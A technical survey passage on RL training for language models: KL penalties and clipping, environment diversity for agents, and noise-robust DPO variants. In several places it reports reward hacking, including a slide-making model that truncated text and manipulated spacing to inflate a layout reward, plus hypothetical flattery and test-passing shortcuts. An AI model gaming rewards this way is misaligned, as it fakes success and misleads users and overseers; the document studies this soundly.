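Most of these developers now use limits that compare the model being trained with the policy that generated the rollouts, not with a frozen starting model. The model can differ from that policy because the developer may update it several times on one batch, or because training is asynchronous and the rollouts may come from an older version. Even with identical weights, the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients can give the same token different probabilities.

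The oldest of these limits is the clip in PPO and GRPO. It applies to each batch separately, so it doesn't limit total drift. With GLM-5's upper bound of 1.28, a token's probability could rise from 0.05 to about 0.59 over ten batches without exceeding the bound in any of them. Huang and colleagues reach a similar view in their theoretical analysis, where the clip limits the sampling problems caused by very large ratios and a KL term keeps the optimisation manageable.

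The clip also doesn't limit the update when a token's advantage is negative and its ratio is large. If the advantage is −1 and the ratio is 10, the formula takes the lower of $10\times(-1)$ and $1.28\times(-1)$, which is −10, so the outdated token gets ten times the usual weight. For agent training, Zhipu AI therefore masks every token whose ratio falls outside a set interval, so that it contributes nothing to the update. The ratio is computed using the probability that the generating software recorded at the time, because the software may change models several times during one long rollout and storing every version would be impractical.

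IcePop, which Zhipu AI uses in its reasoning stage, divides the probability the training software gives a token by the probability the generating software gave it, and drops the token if the ratio falls outside the range from 0.5 to 2. If the generating software gave a token 0.02 and the training software gives it 0.05, the ratio is 2.5, so IcePop drops the token.

The ratio of a token's new probability to its old one can be a poor measure of how much a model has changed. If the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, although the model behaves almost exactly as before. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which a clip at 0.8 allows, although the model now writes something else one time in five. Ivison and colleagues use Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which masks tokens according to an estimate of the total variation between the two policies.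 In the simplified form they use, the estimate is the absolute difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.0009 in the first example and 0.19 in the second.

DeepSeek masks whole responses instead of individual tokens, and only those that scored below their group's average. It also prevents some mismatches between generation and training. DeepSeek's models activate only some parts of the network for each token, and the generation and training software may choose different parts. DeepSeek records the choice made during generation and repeats it during training, which it found crucial for stability. Zhipu AI had a similar problem with the component that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. When that component's selections varied slightly from run to run, performance fell drastically after a few training steps. Zhipu AI fixed this by using a slower, deterministic version.

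These limits do not protect against a wrong reward. Suppose the rollouts are completely fresh and the inference and training software agree exactly. Every ratio then starts at 1, so no mask removes anything. If the reward model overrates flattery, each update still makes flattery more common, and the next batch comes from the more flattering policy. A KL penalty towards a frozen reference model would grow as the policy drifted further. Removing that penalty also removes the guarantee against certain reward errors that follows from its worst-case interpretation.

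Lambert explains the change by saying that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, so the penalty has less to prevent. This is reasonable for mathematics with known answers but weaker for general conversation, where developers still use learned rewards. To limit over-optimisation there, Zhipu AI combines fixed rules, trained reward models and generative reward models. It describes the trained models as easier to exploit and the generative ones as harder to exploit but noisier.

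### Whether Kimi's objective has a KL term

Two accounts of Moonshot AI's Kimi models seem to disagree, but they are compatible because they mean different models by "reference". Lambert says that the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. Huang and colleagues count the methods behind the 2025 Kimi models among those that implicitly keep the policy close to a reference.

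The method goes back to Kimi K1.5. Jiaqi (2025), in *Kimi K1.5 Technical Report*, a set of personal notes on the derivation, starts from a reference model written $\pi_{\theta_i}$, where the index appears to mark the current round of training. Write $\pi_t$ for that policy and $\tau$ for the coefficient. The best policy under a KL penalty towards $\pi_t$ is proportional to $\pi_t\,e^{r/\tau}$. For this policy, $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ equals the reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The developer can therefore fit the log-ratio to the reward by minimising a squared error. With the group's mean reward $\bar r$ in place of the constant, and $\ell = \log(\pi/\pi_t)$, the error is

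$$(r - \bar r - \tau\ell)^2 = (r-\bar r)^2 - 2\tau\Big[(r-\bar r)\,\ell - \tfrac{\tau}{2}\,\ell^2\Big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the new policy, so minimising the error means maximising the bracket. The bracket contains an ordinary policy-gradient term and a penalty on $\ell^2$. Half of $\ell^2$ is a known estimate of the KL divergence, accurate when the two policies are close.

The objective in *Kimi K2.5* also has a squared, KL-like penalty for moving away from the latest sampling policy, which generated the rollouts. It has no term for distance from a frozen starting model. Lambert's description of Kimi K3 rules out a penalty for moving away from a frozen model, but it doesn't clearly rule out a squared penalty like the one in K2.5.

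This term does little to correct for a wrong reward, because its reference moves with the policy. As the theory of reference resets showed, ten rounds with a given coefficient can lead to the same policy as one round with a tenth of that coefficient. Researchers also have a practical reason to move the reference. Huang and colleagues cite long training runs in which the penalty towards a fixed model came to dominate the loss and slowed the updates, until the researchers reset the reference.

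### Why on-policy training stays close without a penalty

A model trained on its own rollouts tends to stay near its starting point even when $\beta$ is zero. Lambert reports the main evidence from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), which found that among the many policies that can solve a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning tends towards those with a small KL divergence from the original model. At equal performance on the new task, these models also forgot less of what they could do before. The divergence on the new task's data predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96. *RL's Razor* also tested whether the benefit came from lowering the probability of bad responses, and found that the on-policy data explained all of it.

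The reason is easiest to see with a 0-or-1 reward. Let $p$ be the original model's pass rate on a prompt, and let $\pi_S$ be the original model restricted to its successful responses. Any policy $\pi$ that always succeeds satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_S) - \log p$$

The closest perfect policy is therefore $\pi_S$, which keeps the original model's successes in their original proportions. Suppose the model solves a problem by method A 15% of the time and by method B 5% of the time, and fails otherwise. The closest perfect policy uses A three quarters of the time and has a divergence of $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. Reinforcement learning may settle entirely on A, since A is more common at the start, which gives a divergence of about 1.9. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher that always uses B gives 3.0. If the teacher uses a method that the original model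 used one time in a thousand, the divergence is 6.9, even though all four policies have a pass rate of 1.

Lambert also describes an experiment in which Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to navigate using directions such as north and east, then tested it with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the left-and-right test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

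The policy tends to stay close to the original model, but this tendency does not limit how far it can drift. The tendency also depends on the rollouts coming from the current model, which is only approximately true in asynchronous training, and the terminal agents still collapsed in some runs. Staying close to the original model also does not correct a wrong reward. If method A in the example is a shortcut that passes the tests without solving the problem, it is still the most common rewarded response, and a policy that stays close to the original model will keep using it.

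## Reported use and tests of environment diversity in agentic training

Developers of agents have put much of their effort into widening the range of situations a model meets in training, which penalties and trust regions do not affect. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls a diverse set of tasks "crucial for enhancing model robustness". The training objective is still an average over those tasks, so any robustness has to come from the tasks themselves.

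### How developers build an environment

An environment for an agent needs source material, tools, a task, a checker and usually a difficulty filter. For software engineering, the source material comes mostly from GitHub. DeepSeek mined millions of issues (bug reports or feature requests) together with the code changes that resolved them. For each pair, an agent installs the project and its dependencies in an isolated sandbox. The model's task is to resolve the issue, and the project's tests are the checker. DeepSeek accepts the environment only if the original fix makes at least one failing test pass and breaks no test that passed before.

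Zhipu AI builds its software environments for *GLM-5* in much the same way. For command-line tasks, an agent creates the task, the sandbox and the tests, starting from either real examples or web pages about code. In the web-page version, the agent that wrote the task also runs the validation script and revises its work until the script passes. This catches tasks that don't run, but it is less likely to catch a misunderstanding that the agent has built into both the task and its tests.

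A faulty checker can undo the benefit of varied tasks. When Zhipu AI trained a model to make slides, part of the reward came from measurements of the rendered layout, and the model learned to raise this reward by cutting off overlong text and manipulating the spacing. The team closed these loopholes in the renderer. If it had only added more slide topics, the model could have used the same tricks on them.

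Zhipu AI and DeepSeek filter search questions by difficulty, favouring those that existing models get wrong. Zhipu AI drops any question that a model without tools answers correctly at least once in eight attempts, and any that an early search agent solves in a few steps. DeepSeek keeps a question only if the reference answer is right and several differently configured agents all answered wrongly. Both developers filter before training, so the selection doesn't adjust to the current model's weaknesses as it would under a worst-group objective.

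In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) instead adjust the difficulty during training. They wrote 400 environments by hand, each with one program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty level and another that checks the answers. In the sorting environment, the list gets about 10% longer at each level. Training starts at level 0 and adds the next level once the model correctly answers at least 90% of the problems at the current top level. They also tried having language models build the environments, but found it hard to get unambiguous tasks and reliable checkers without human help.

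### One task in DeepSeek's synthesis pipeline

DeepSeek does automate this work for what it calls general agent tasks. Its report includes a trip-planning task that shows the steps.

1. An agent receives a category, here planning a travel itinerary, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. It collects data and stores them in a database.
2. The agent writes tools for this database. The trip environment has 15, including functions that list a city's hotels, look up a restaurant's details and submit the finished plan.
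3. The agent writes a simple task, a function that solves it and a function that verifies the solution. The solving function may use the tools and ordinary logic but can't read the database directly, so the task must be solvable with the tools that the model will have. If the verifier rejects the solution, the agent revises the functions until it passes.
4. The agent makes the task harder in several rounds, updates both functions and adds tools where necessary.

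In the finished task, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The rules for the second day depend on the price of the hotel. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. If the hotel costs between 500 and 800 yuan, there is no limit on the meals, only one restaurant needs the 4.0 rating, and the attraction may cost up to 180 yuan. A plan with an 850-yuan hotel and meals at 200 and 170 yuan therefore fails, but the same meals are allowed with a 600-yuan hotel. Checking a plan takes a few comparisons, although finding a valid one requires searching through many combinations.

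The third step proves that the verifier accepts at least one answer to the task, but not that it rejects every bad one. If the agent forgot to make the verifier check for repeated restaurants, its own solution would still pass, and so would a plan with the same restaurant every evening.

As a last step, DeepSeek keeps only tasks that its model solves at least once in 100 attempts, which leaves 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. A task with a true pass rate of 1% has a 63% chance of being kept, and one with a pass rate of 0.1% has a 10% chance. The filter removes tasks made impossible by a mistake, but it also removes sound tasks that the model fails every time. DeepSeek therefore drops some of the environments that a worst-group objective would weight most heavily.

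### What the reported counts measure

DeepSeek reports over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, but only the 4,417 general agent tasks, about 5% of the prompts, belong to those environments. The rest are 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 coding tasks and 5,908 code-interpreter tasks, all of which use real tools. The 1,800 figure also excludes the tens of thousands of software environments that DeepSeek built from GitHub.

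Zhipu AI reports over 10,000 software environments, drawn from thousands of projects in nine programming languages, plus thousands of command-line environments. Counted the same way, DeepSeek's total would also be in the tens of thousands. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes large-scale synthesis of agent data and a reinforcement learning stage that mixes real and synthetic environments.

Some developers count sandboxes instead. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Kimi K3 trained in 51 million microVMs (small virtual machines). Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions tens of thousands of sandboxes running at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single unit of DeepSeek's platform, with about 160 machines, serves about 3 million sandboxes a day and up to 380,000 at once.

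A sandbox count is a poor measure of diversity, because the same task can run in many sandboxes. The coding-agent training system described in *LEGO-RL* (2026) starts a fresh sandbox for every trial. If Moonshot AI did the same, 25,000 tasks with 32 rollouts each, repeated 64 times, would already use 51 million sandboxes. DeepSeek's daily figure includes evaluation as well as training. A remark about storage is better evidence of variety at DeepSeek: many tasks need their own code, software versions and services, so the platform has to handle many machine images that it seldom reuses.

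| Source | Reported figure | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 1,827 synthesised environments | A database with tools and, on average, 2.4 tasks |
| *GLM-5* | Over 10,000 software environments | A problem from a real project, with tests |
| Zeng and colleagues | 400 environments | A program that generates unlimited problems of one kind |
| codepointer, on Kimi K3 | 51 million sandboxes | A virtual machine |
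| *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* | Tens of thousands of sandboxes at once | A running sandbox |

The table is not enough to rank these developers by diversity, because ten thousand coding problems may exercise a narrower range of skills than a few hundred generators.

### DeepSeek's test of transfer

To test whether training on the synthesised tasks generalises to other environments, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning on those tasks alone to a version of V3.2 that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. It then tested the model on Tau2Bench, in which the model handles customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, in which it works with outside software through a common interface for tools. The model improved substantially on all three benchmarks, though their environments were not part of its reinforcement learning. By comparison,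 the reinforcement learning for V3.2-Exp, an earlier model, covered only search and code and brought no improvement on these benchmarks.

The null result for search and code suggests that practice with some tools doesn't always carry over to others. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of diversity, because the two models also differ in the kind of task, in whether the environments are real or synthetic, and in the rest of their training history. DeepSeek didn't train a version on fewer of the 1,827 environments, for example 100, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the number mattered. The synthesised tasks also resemble the benchmarks: learning to plan trips by querying hotel and transport records is relevant practice for airline customer service. DeepSeek's result therefore supports training on the right kind of environment more clearly than it supports using many environments.

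### Experiments that vary the number of environments

A cleaner test spreads the same amount of data over more kinds of task. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B Base separately on two sets of 20,000 problems. The first set came from a single environment, in which the model writes a program that matches given inputs and outputs. The second had 5,000 problems from that environment and 5,000 from each of three others, where the tasks are to find an input that gives a stated output, to predict a program's output, and to find an input that makes a test fail.

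The version trained on four environments did better on mathematics, which neither version had been trained on. On programming, it scored slightly lower on pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, but higher on pass@10, the chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The two measures can rank models differently because pass@10 gives more credit for solving many problems occasionally than for solving fewer problems reliably. For example, on a set of two problems, a model that always solves one and never solves the other scores 0.5 on both measures, while a model that solves each 45% of the time scores 0.45 on pass@1 but 0.997 on pass@10. For a user who gets a single answer, the more diverse training in this experiment made programming slightly less reliable.

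More data of the same kind helped much less. When Sancaktar and colleagues increased the number of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000, performance still levelled off early. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000 real ones, with the same training budget, improved Qwen3-8B's programming. Its mathematics stayed the same or got slightly worse, while Llama3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B improved in mathematics, so the effect of added variety on other subjects can differ between models.

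Zeng and colleagues varied the number of environments over a wider range, training each of four models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments under identical settings. The smallest set contained only multiplication, the next added division, sorting and a number game, and each larger set included all the smaller ones. They tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. For all four models, accuracy rose with each increase in the number of environments. Data volume can't explain this, because even the multiplication environment can generate as many problems as training requires.

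The experiment uses only one nested sequence of environment sets, so part of the effect may depend on which environments came first. The first is multiplication, which is particularly narrow training on its own. Repeating the experiment with a different first environment, or with several random sets of 16, would show how much the choice matters. The test environments also come from the same collection as the training ones and share its format of short, self-contained puzzles. The experiment therefore doesn't test anything like an agent working with an unfamiliar company database.

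Training on the full set of 400 environments did help on outside benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 training problems. After about 1,100 GPU-hours in the new environments, its average over six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing on the original data for another 3,600 GPU-hours added only 0.49. But besides more varied tasks, the new training supplied fresh problems and adjusted their difficulty. In a separate comparison on the same 256 environments, the researchers found that adjustable difficulty worked better than a fixed range of levels, so some of the 3.37 points probably come from the difficulty adjustment.

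*EnvFactory* (2026) reports training three Qwen3 models on 50, 75 and 85 environments in which the model uses tools over several turns. Scores on BFCL-v3, a test of tool use, rose at each step. The researchers see diminishing returns because the step from 50 to 75 helped more than the step from 75 to 85. However, the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would be smaller even if every environment helped equally. The larger sets also contained more training data, unless the smaller sets had extra tasks to make up the difference. The full version, with 85 environments and 2,575 tasks, beat rival methods that used far more of both, which is a good reason not to treat the number of environments as a measure of quality.

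On balance, the experiments suggest that adding different kinds of task improves average performance on tasks the model hasn't seen. Whether it also makes the model robust depends on which failures the added tasks expose.

### What an average over many environments protects against

Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time in 100 environments and never succeeds in one more. Its average is

$$\frac{100\times 0.8 + 1\times 0}{101} \approx 0.792$$

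which is less than one point below the 0.8 it would have without the failure. Now suppose an update would raise the failing environment to 0.8 but cost each of the others one percentage point. The average would fall from 0.792 to 0.790, so a developer who maximises it would reject the update. The worst score would rise from 0 to 0.79, so a developer with a worst-group objective would accept it.

Adding environments makes this problem worse. With 100 other environments, the repair raises the average only if each of them loses less than 0.8 points. With 1,000, the limit is 0.08 points. A wider collection is more likely to include the environment that matters to a particular user, but that environment then has less weight in the average.

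A plain average can still prevent many failures, because it discourages habits that work in only a few environments. Suppose that calling the tools in a fixed order succeeds 90% of the time where it works and never elsewhere, while reading each tool's description first succeeds 80% of the time everywhere. In a single environment where the fixed order works, training favours it. If it works in only half of 100 environments, its average drops to 45% and training favours reading the descriptions. Diversity is implicit robustness in the sense that it makes training favour the more reliable habit without a change to the objective.

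If the fixed order fails in just 5 of the 100 environments, though, its average is 0.855 and it wins again. It has to fail in more than 11% of them before the average turns against it. Below that level, only a change in the weights makes the safer habit win. (This assumes that the model must choose one habit for all environments. A model that can recognise the five exceptions could read the descriptions there and use the fixed order elsewhere, and the average would reward it for doing so.)

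Sancaktar and colleagues found some protection of this kind. When they trained a model on a single programming environment, it improved mostly on the easy problems in their test and got worse on the medium ones. When they trained it on four environments with the same number of problems, it no longer overfitted to easy problems, even though they hadn't given medium problems any extra weight.

Reweighting can't protect against conditions missing from the training data, so only new environments can help. Developers also remove some conditions on purpose. Zhipu AI excludes rollouts in which the sandbox crashed, since the failure wasn't the model's fault and would add noise. This is sensible for training, but it gives the model less practice with machines that crash, which its users may well have.

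Extra weight also has no effect under GRPO when every rollout in a group fails. At a pass rate of 5%, though, 56% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one success, so sampling the environment more often would help.

Common training practice can even reduce a failing environment's share of the training update. Zeng and colleagues choose environments with equal probability but then discard every prompt on which all rollouts earn the same reward, much as Microsoft AI's pass-rate filter does. An environment where every rollout fails with the same reward therefore contributes nothing to the update. Many of their environments give partial credit, which makes identical rewards less likely.

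At least one developer, Moonshot AI, has done the opposite. Sancaktar and colleagues note that it sampled problems with lower success rates more often when training Kimi K1.5. Sampling a problem twice as often has the same effect on the expected update as doubling its weight. If a sampling rule counts as part of the objective, this one meets the test for an explicit robust objective, though only at the level of prompts.

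### Evidence on the worst environments

The average scores in these experiments can't show whether the weakest environments improved. Zeng and colleagues report mean accuracy over their 50 test environments, which could rise by ten points even if accuracy collapsed in one of them. They also record difficulty levels, which partly show how progress varied between environments. After 400 training steps on 256 environments, the highest level the models had reached in each environment ranged from 0 to 12. In an environment still at level 0, the model hadn't yet reached 90% accuracy on the easiest problems. But levels aren't comparable between environments, so a low level can also mean that an environment's easiest problems are hard.

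DeepSeek's results on Tau2Bench come closer to a worst-environment score. The final V3.2 model averages 80.3, with 96.2 on telecom, 81.1 on retail and 63.8 on airline. The airline domain is the weakest despite its similarity to trip planning, so a worst-group objective would concentrate on it.

With many environments, the lowest score is hard to measure. Zeng and colleagues test each environment with 50 problems and one answer per problem, so the measured score for an environment with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. If all 50 environments had that true accuracy, the lowest measured score would be around 34% purely by chance. With 500 problems per environment, it would be around 45%.

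## Released code and recipes for learning from noisy preferences

More varied data doesn't correct a wrong label. If an annotator picks the worse of two answers, training pushes the model towards it, and a larger set of comparisons contains more such mistakes. *ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that found noise levels of 20% to 40% in preference data from both people and language models. Researchers have responded with modified losses, mostly variants of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). They often call these losses robust, usually meaning that they tolerate wrong labels rather than that they put extra weight on bad outcomes. The main exception is a min-max objective in *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on an open-weight model for businesses.

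### How a flipped label affects DPO

DPO starts from the same fact as Kimi's objective: under the best KL-penalised policy, the reward of a response equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so DPO needs no reward model. For a pair in which the label prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, it computes the margin

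$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

and minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$, averaged over all pairs. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. At a margin of 2 the loss is 0.127.

The loss pushes the margin $m$ up with a strength of $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.12 at a margin of 2. If the annotator flipped the label on such a pair, the margin in favour of the labelled winner is −2, the loss is 2.127, and the push is in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.88, about seven times that of the correctly labelled pair.

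If one label in ten is flipped on otherwise similar pairs, the gradients from correct and flipped labels cancel at a margin of $\ln 9\approx 2.2$. The model still ranks the better answer higher, but by less than it would with clean labels. However, if the model can memorise individual pairs, it can lower the loss further by learning the wrong preference on every flipped one.

### Corrections for a known flip rate

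Conservative DPO assumes that each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and averages the losses for the two possible labels. This is also known as label smoothing:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe earlier fixes for noisy preferences as heuristics that lack a complete theory. Their robust DPO subtracts the loss for the opposite label:

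$$L_{\text{rob}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Both formulas assume that labels flip at random and at the same rate on every pair, and the developer has to supply that rate. The table compares the losses for a pair where the model favours the better answer by a margin of 2, with an assumed flip rate of 0.1. The last two columns average over correct and flipped labels when one label in ten is actually flipped.

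| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average loss | Average push towards the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.327 | 0.019 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.327 | 1.927 | 0.487 | −0.061 |
| Robust DPO | −0.123 | 2.377 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

Robust DPO gives the correctly labelled pair a negative loss to compensate for the flipped ones. The average loss over both kinds of label is $0.9\times(-0.123) + 0.1\times 2.377 = 0.127$, and the average push is 0.119. Both equal the values DPO would give with clean labels. The negative loss doesn't cause problems in training because training uses only the slope of the loss.

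Conservative DPO makes the model less confident but doesn't undo the noise. When the data contain flipped labels, it adds the assumed noise to the actual noise. The average push in the table is negative because the margin of 2 is already above the value of about 1.5 where this loss would settle. On a single pair with a fixed label, the margin stops growing at 2.2, which limits how far the model can go in memorising a mistake.

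Robust DPO has no such stopping point, because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Its correction becomes less reliable as the noise rises. At a flip rate of 0.4, the same pair has a loss of −3.87 with a correct label and 6.13 with a flipped one, and only the average over many pairs comes back to 0.127.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) makes no assumption about flips. It addresses a different weakness of DPO, which appears when annotators always prefer one answer to another. DPO then keeps raising the margin without limit, and the KL penalty loses its hold. IPO replaces the logarithm with a squared error:

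$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \frac{(m - \tfrac{1}{2})^2}{\beta^2}$$

The loss pulls every margin towards 0.5, so it lowers a margin of 2. If annotators flip a pair's label one time in ten, the margin that minimizes the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which weakens the preference but keeps its direction.

### The worst case in Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, apply distributionally robust optimisation to the preference pairs. Their loss, Dr. DPO, has one extra parameter $\beta'$:

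$$L_{\text{Dr}} = -\beta'\log\,\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\log\sigma(m)}{\beta'}\right)\right]$$

Dr. DPO optimises the model's log-likelihood on whichever dataset near the training data makes it highest. This is a best case, although the paper describes it as optimising against worst-case pairs. In the paper's own example, one pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and the other −1.0, and with $\beta' = 0.1$ the weights are about 2 and 0. A worst-case objective would give more weight to the second pair. In terms of the entropic risk measure, Dr. DPO is risk-seeking over pairs.

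Giving high-loss pairs less weight is sensible when labels are flipped. Suppose one label in ten is flipped and the model favours the better answer by a margin of 2 on every pair. An ordinary worst-case objective that multiplies each pair's weight by the exponential of its loss would raise the flipped pairs' share of the total weight from 10% to 45%. Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$ lowers it to 1.5%.

With the default $\beta' = 1$, the developer also doesn't need to know the flip rate. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the average $\sigma(m)$. Random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ change that average to $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)$ times its clean value, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

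Dr. DPO can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that contradicts most of the others. Suppose most comparisons favour confident answers, and a few correctly favour a cautious answer about drug doses. A model that has learned to prefer confidence will have a high loss on those few, so Dr. DPO will give them less weight, whereas a worst-group objective would give them more. A developer who is worried about both noisy labels and rare failures therefore needs something besides the loss, such as a second annotator, to tell wrong labels from unusual but correct ones.

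None of these variants has an explicit robust objective. Conservative DPO, robust DPO and IPO are averages, and Dr. DPO gives bad cases less weight than their frequency would. An extension proposed in *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) does have one, because it maximises the policy's improvement under the least favourable of a family of reward models that all fit the preference data reasonably well.

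### Experiments with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues randomly flipped between 0% and 40% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 helpful and harmless dialogues, and trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the result. They measured how often the trained model ranked a test pair correctly (preference accuracy) and how often GPT-4 rated the model's response above the one annotators chose (win rate).

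| Loss | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Conservative DPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| Robust DPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

The accuracy columns are consistent with the formulas. Conservative DPO hardly differs from DPO, robust DPO recovers a little of the lost accuracy, and Dr. DPO does best at every noise level. The win rates are harder to believe, because Dr. DPO's is 5 points higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with none, even though the model ranks test pairs less accurately. Flipping labels shouldn't improve a model, so some of the gain may come from chance or from side effects of the noise, such as the model staying closer to the reference model. Staying closer wouldn't explain why Dr.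 DPO beats DPO, since the divergence that Wu and colleagues report at 40% flips is almost the same for both, at 8.32 for DPO and 7.96 for Dr. DPO.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also found that robust DPO held up better than plain or label-smoothed DPO on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogues. It is less clear how badly noise hurts DPO itself. *ROPO* cites a result in which a 10% increase in the noise rate could lower DPO's win rate by 30%. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate by only a tenth.

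On ordinary data, only Dr. DPO beats DPO on both accuracy and win rate. Robust DPO is slightly more accurate but has a lower win rate, and both conservative DPO and IPO lose about 3 points of win rate. Wu and colleagues attribute Dr. DPO's gain to wrong labels already in the original dataset. This is plausible, since they also note that robust DPO improved on the same data with an assumed flip rate of 0.1. But down-weighting pairs that are hard for the model could also help in other ways, such as by keeping it from fitting comparisons on which annotators simply disagree. On the larger Llama 2 13B, the win rates were 59.1% for DPO, 53.5% for conservative DPO, 60.5% for robust DPO and 63.7% for Dr. DPO.

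Random flips are also the easiest kind of noise for these methods to handle. Real annotators make more mistakes on long or technical answers, and they tend to make the same ones. If most of them prefer the longer answer even when it is worse, more than half the labels on those pairs are wrong, and no loss computed only from the labels can recover the right preference.

### Command A's min-max objective

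Cohere did use an explicit robust objective in a released model, the 111-billion-parameter Command A. The method is Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO), which Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, had developed at the company. It has two policies. The generator $\pi$ writes an answer $y_1$, and the improver $\pi_\dagger$ reads that answer and writes a revision $y_2$. With $P(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)$ for the probability that a judge prefers the revision, the objective is

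$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi_\dagger}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[P(y_2\succ y_1\mid x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\dagger\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

The improver is trained to write revisions that the judge prefers, and the generator to write answers that leave little to improve. Both objectives include a KL penalty.

The formula passes the test because it optimises the generator against a stated set of opponents, namely all possible improvers. It also weights bad comparisons beyond their frequency. When the improver plays its best strategy, the cost to the generator of writing $y_1$, apart from the generator's own KL penalty, is

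$$\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y_2\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_1)}\left[e^{P(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)/\beta}\right]$$

Suppose 1% of the reference model's revisions always beat the answer and the other 99% never do. The average chance of an improvement is then 0.01. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value that Choi and colleagues use for summaries, the penalty is 0.95, close to the worst case. With $\beta = 1$, it is 0.017, so SRPO's robustness depends heavily on $\beta$.

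The policy that DPO or IPO learns depends on which answers the model used to build the preference dataset happened to write. SRPO guards against this problem, which the other preference losses don't address. Choi and colleagues show this with three possible answers. The third beats the first 70% of the time and the second 75% of the time, but the first beats the second 99% of the time. If the dataset contains all three equally often, IPO's best policy favours the third answer. If 70% of the sampled answers are the second one, IPO favours the first, because it almost always beats the second. SRPO favours the third answer in both cases, with a probability of about 39% at $\beta = 1$.

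This protection doesn't cover flipped labels, which SRPO treats as real preferences. It also doesn't cover rare disasters, because the objective still averages over prompts and over the generator's own answers. If the generator gives dangerous advice one time in a hundred, that answer has a weight of 1% in the objective.

In practice, Cohere doesn't have to train two opponents against each other. Choi and colleagues prove that the solution of the min-max problem also minimises an ordinary squared error. One language model plays both roles, and sees the earlier answer in its prompt when it acts as the improver. Write $\ell(y) = \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for an answer and $\ell(y'\mid y)$ for the same ratio when the model revises $y$ into $y'$. The main part of the loss for one labelled pair is then

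$$\Big[\beta\big(\ell(y_w\mid y_l) + \ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l\mid y_w) - \ell(y_l)\big) - 1\Big]^2$$

A second term trains the improver alone, and the training software averages the total over pairs. Someone who saw only this code would classify SRPO as an average. Cohere derived that average from a worst case, the reverse of what happened with the KL penalty, where theorists started from an average and found a worst case in it. The test uses the formula that the developer wrote, and Cohere's report gives the min-max version.

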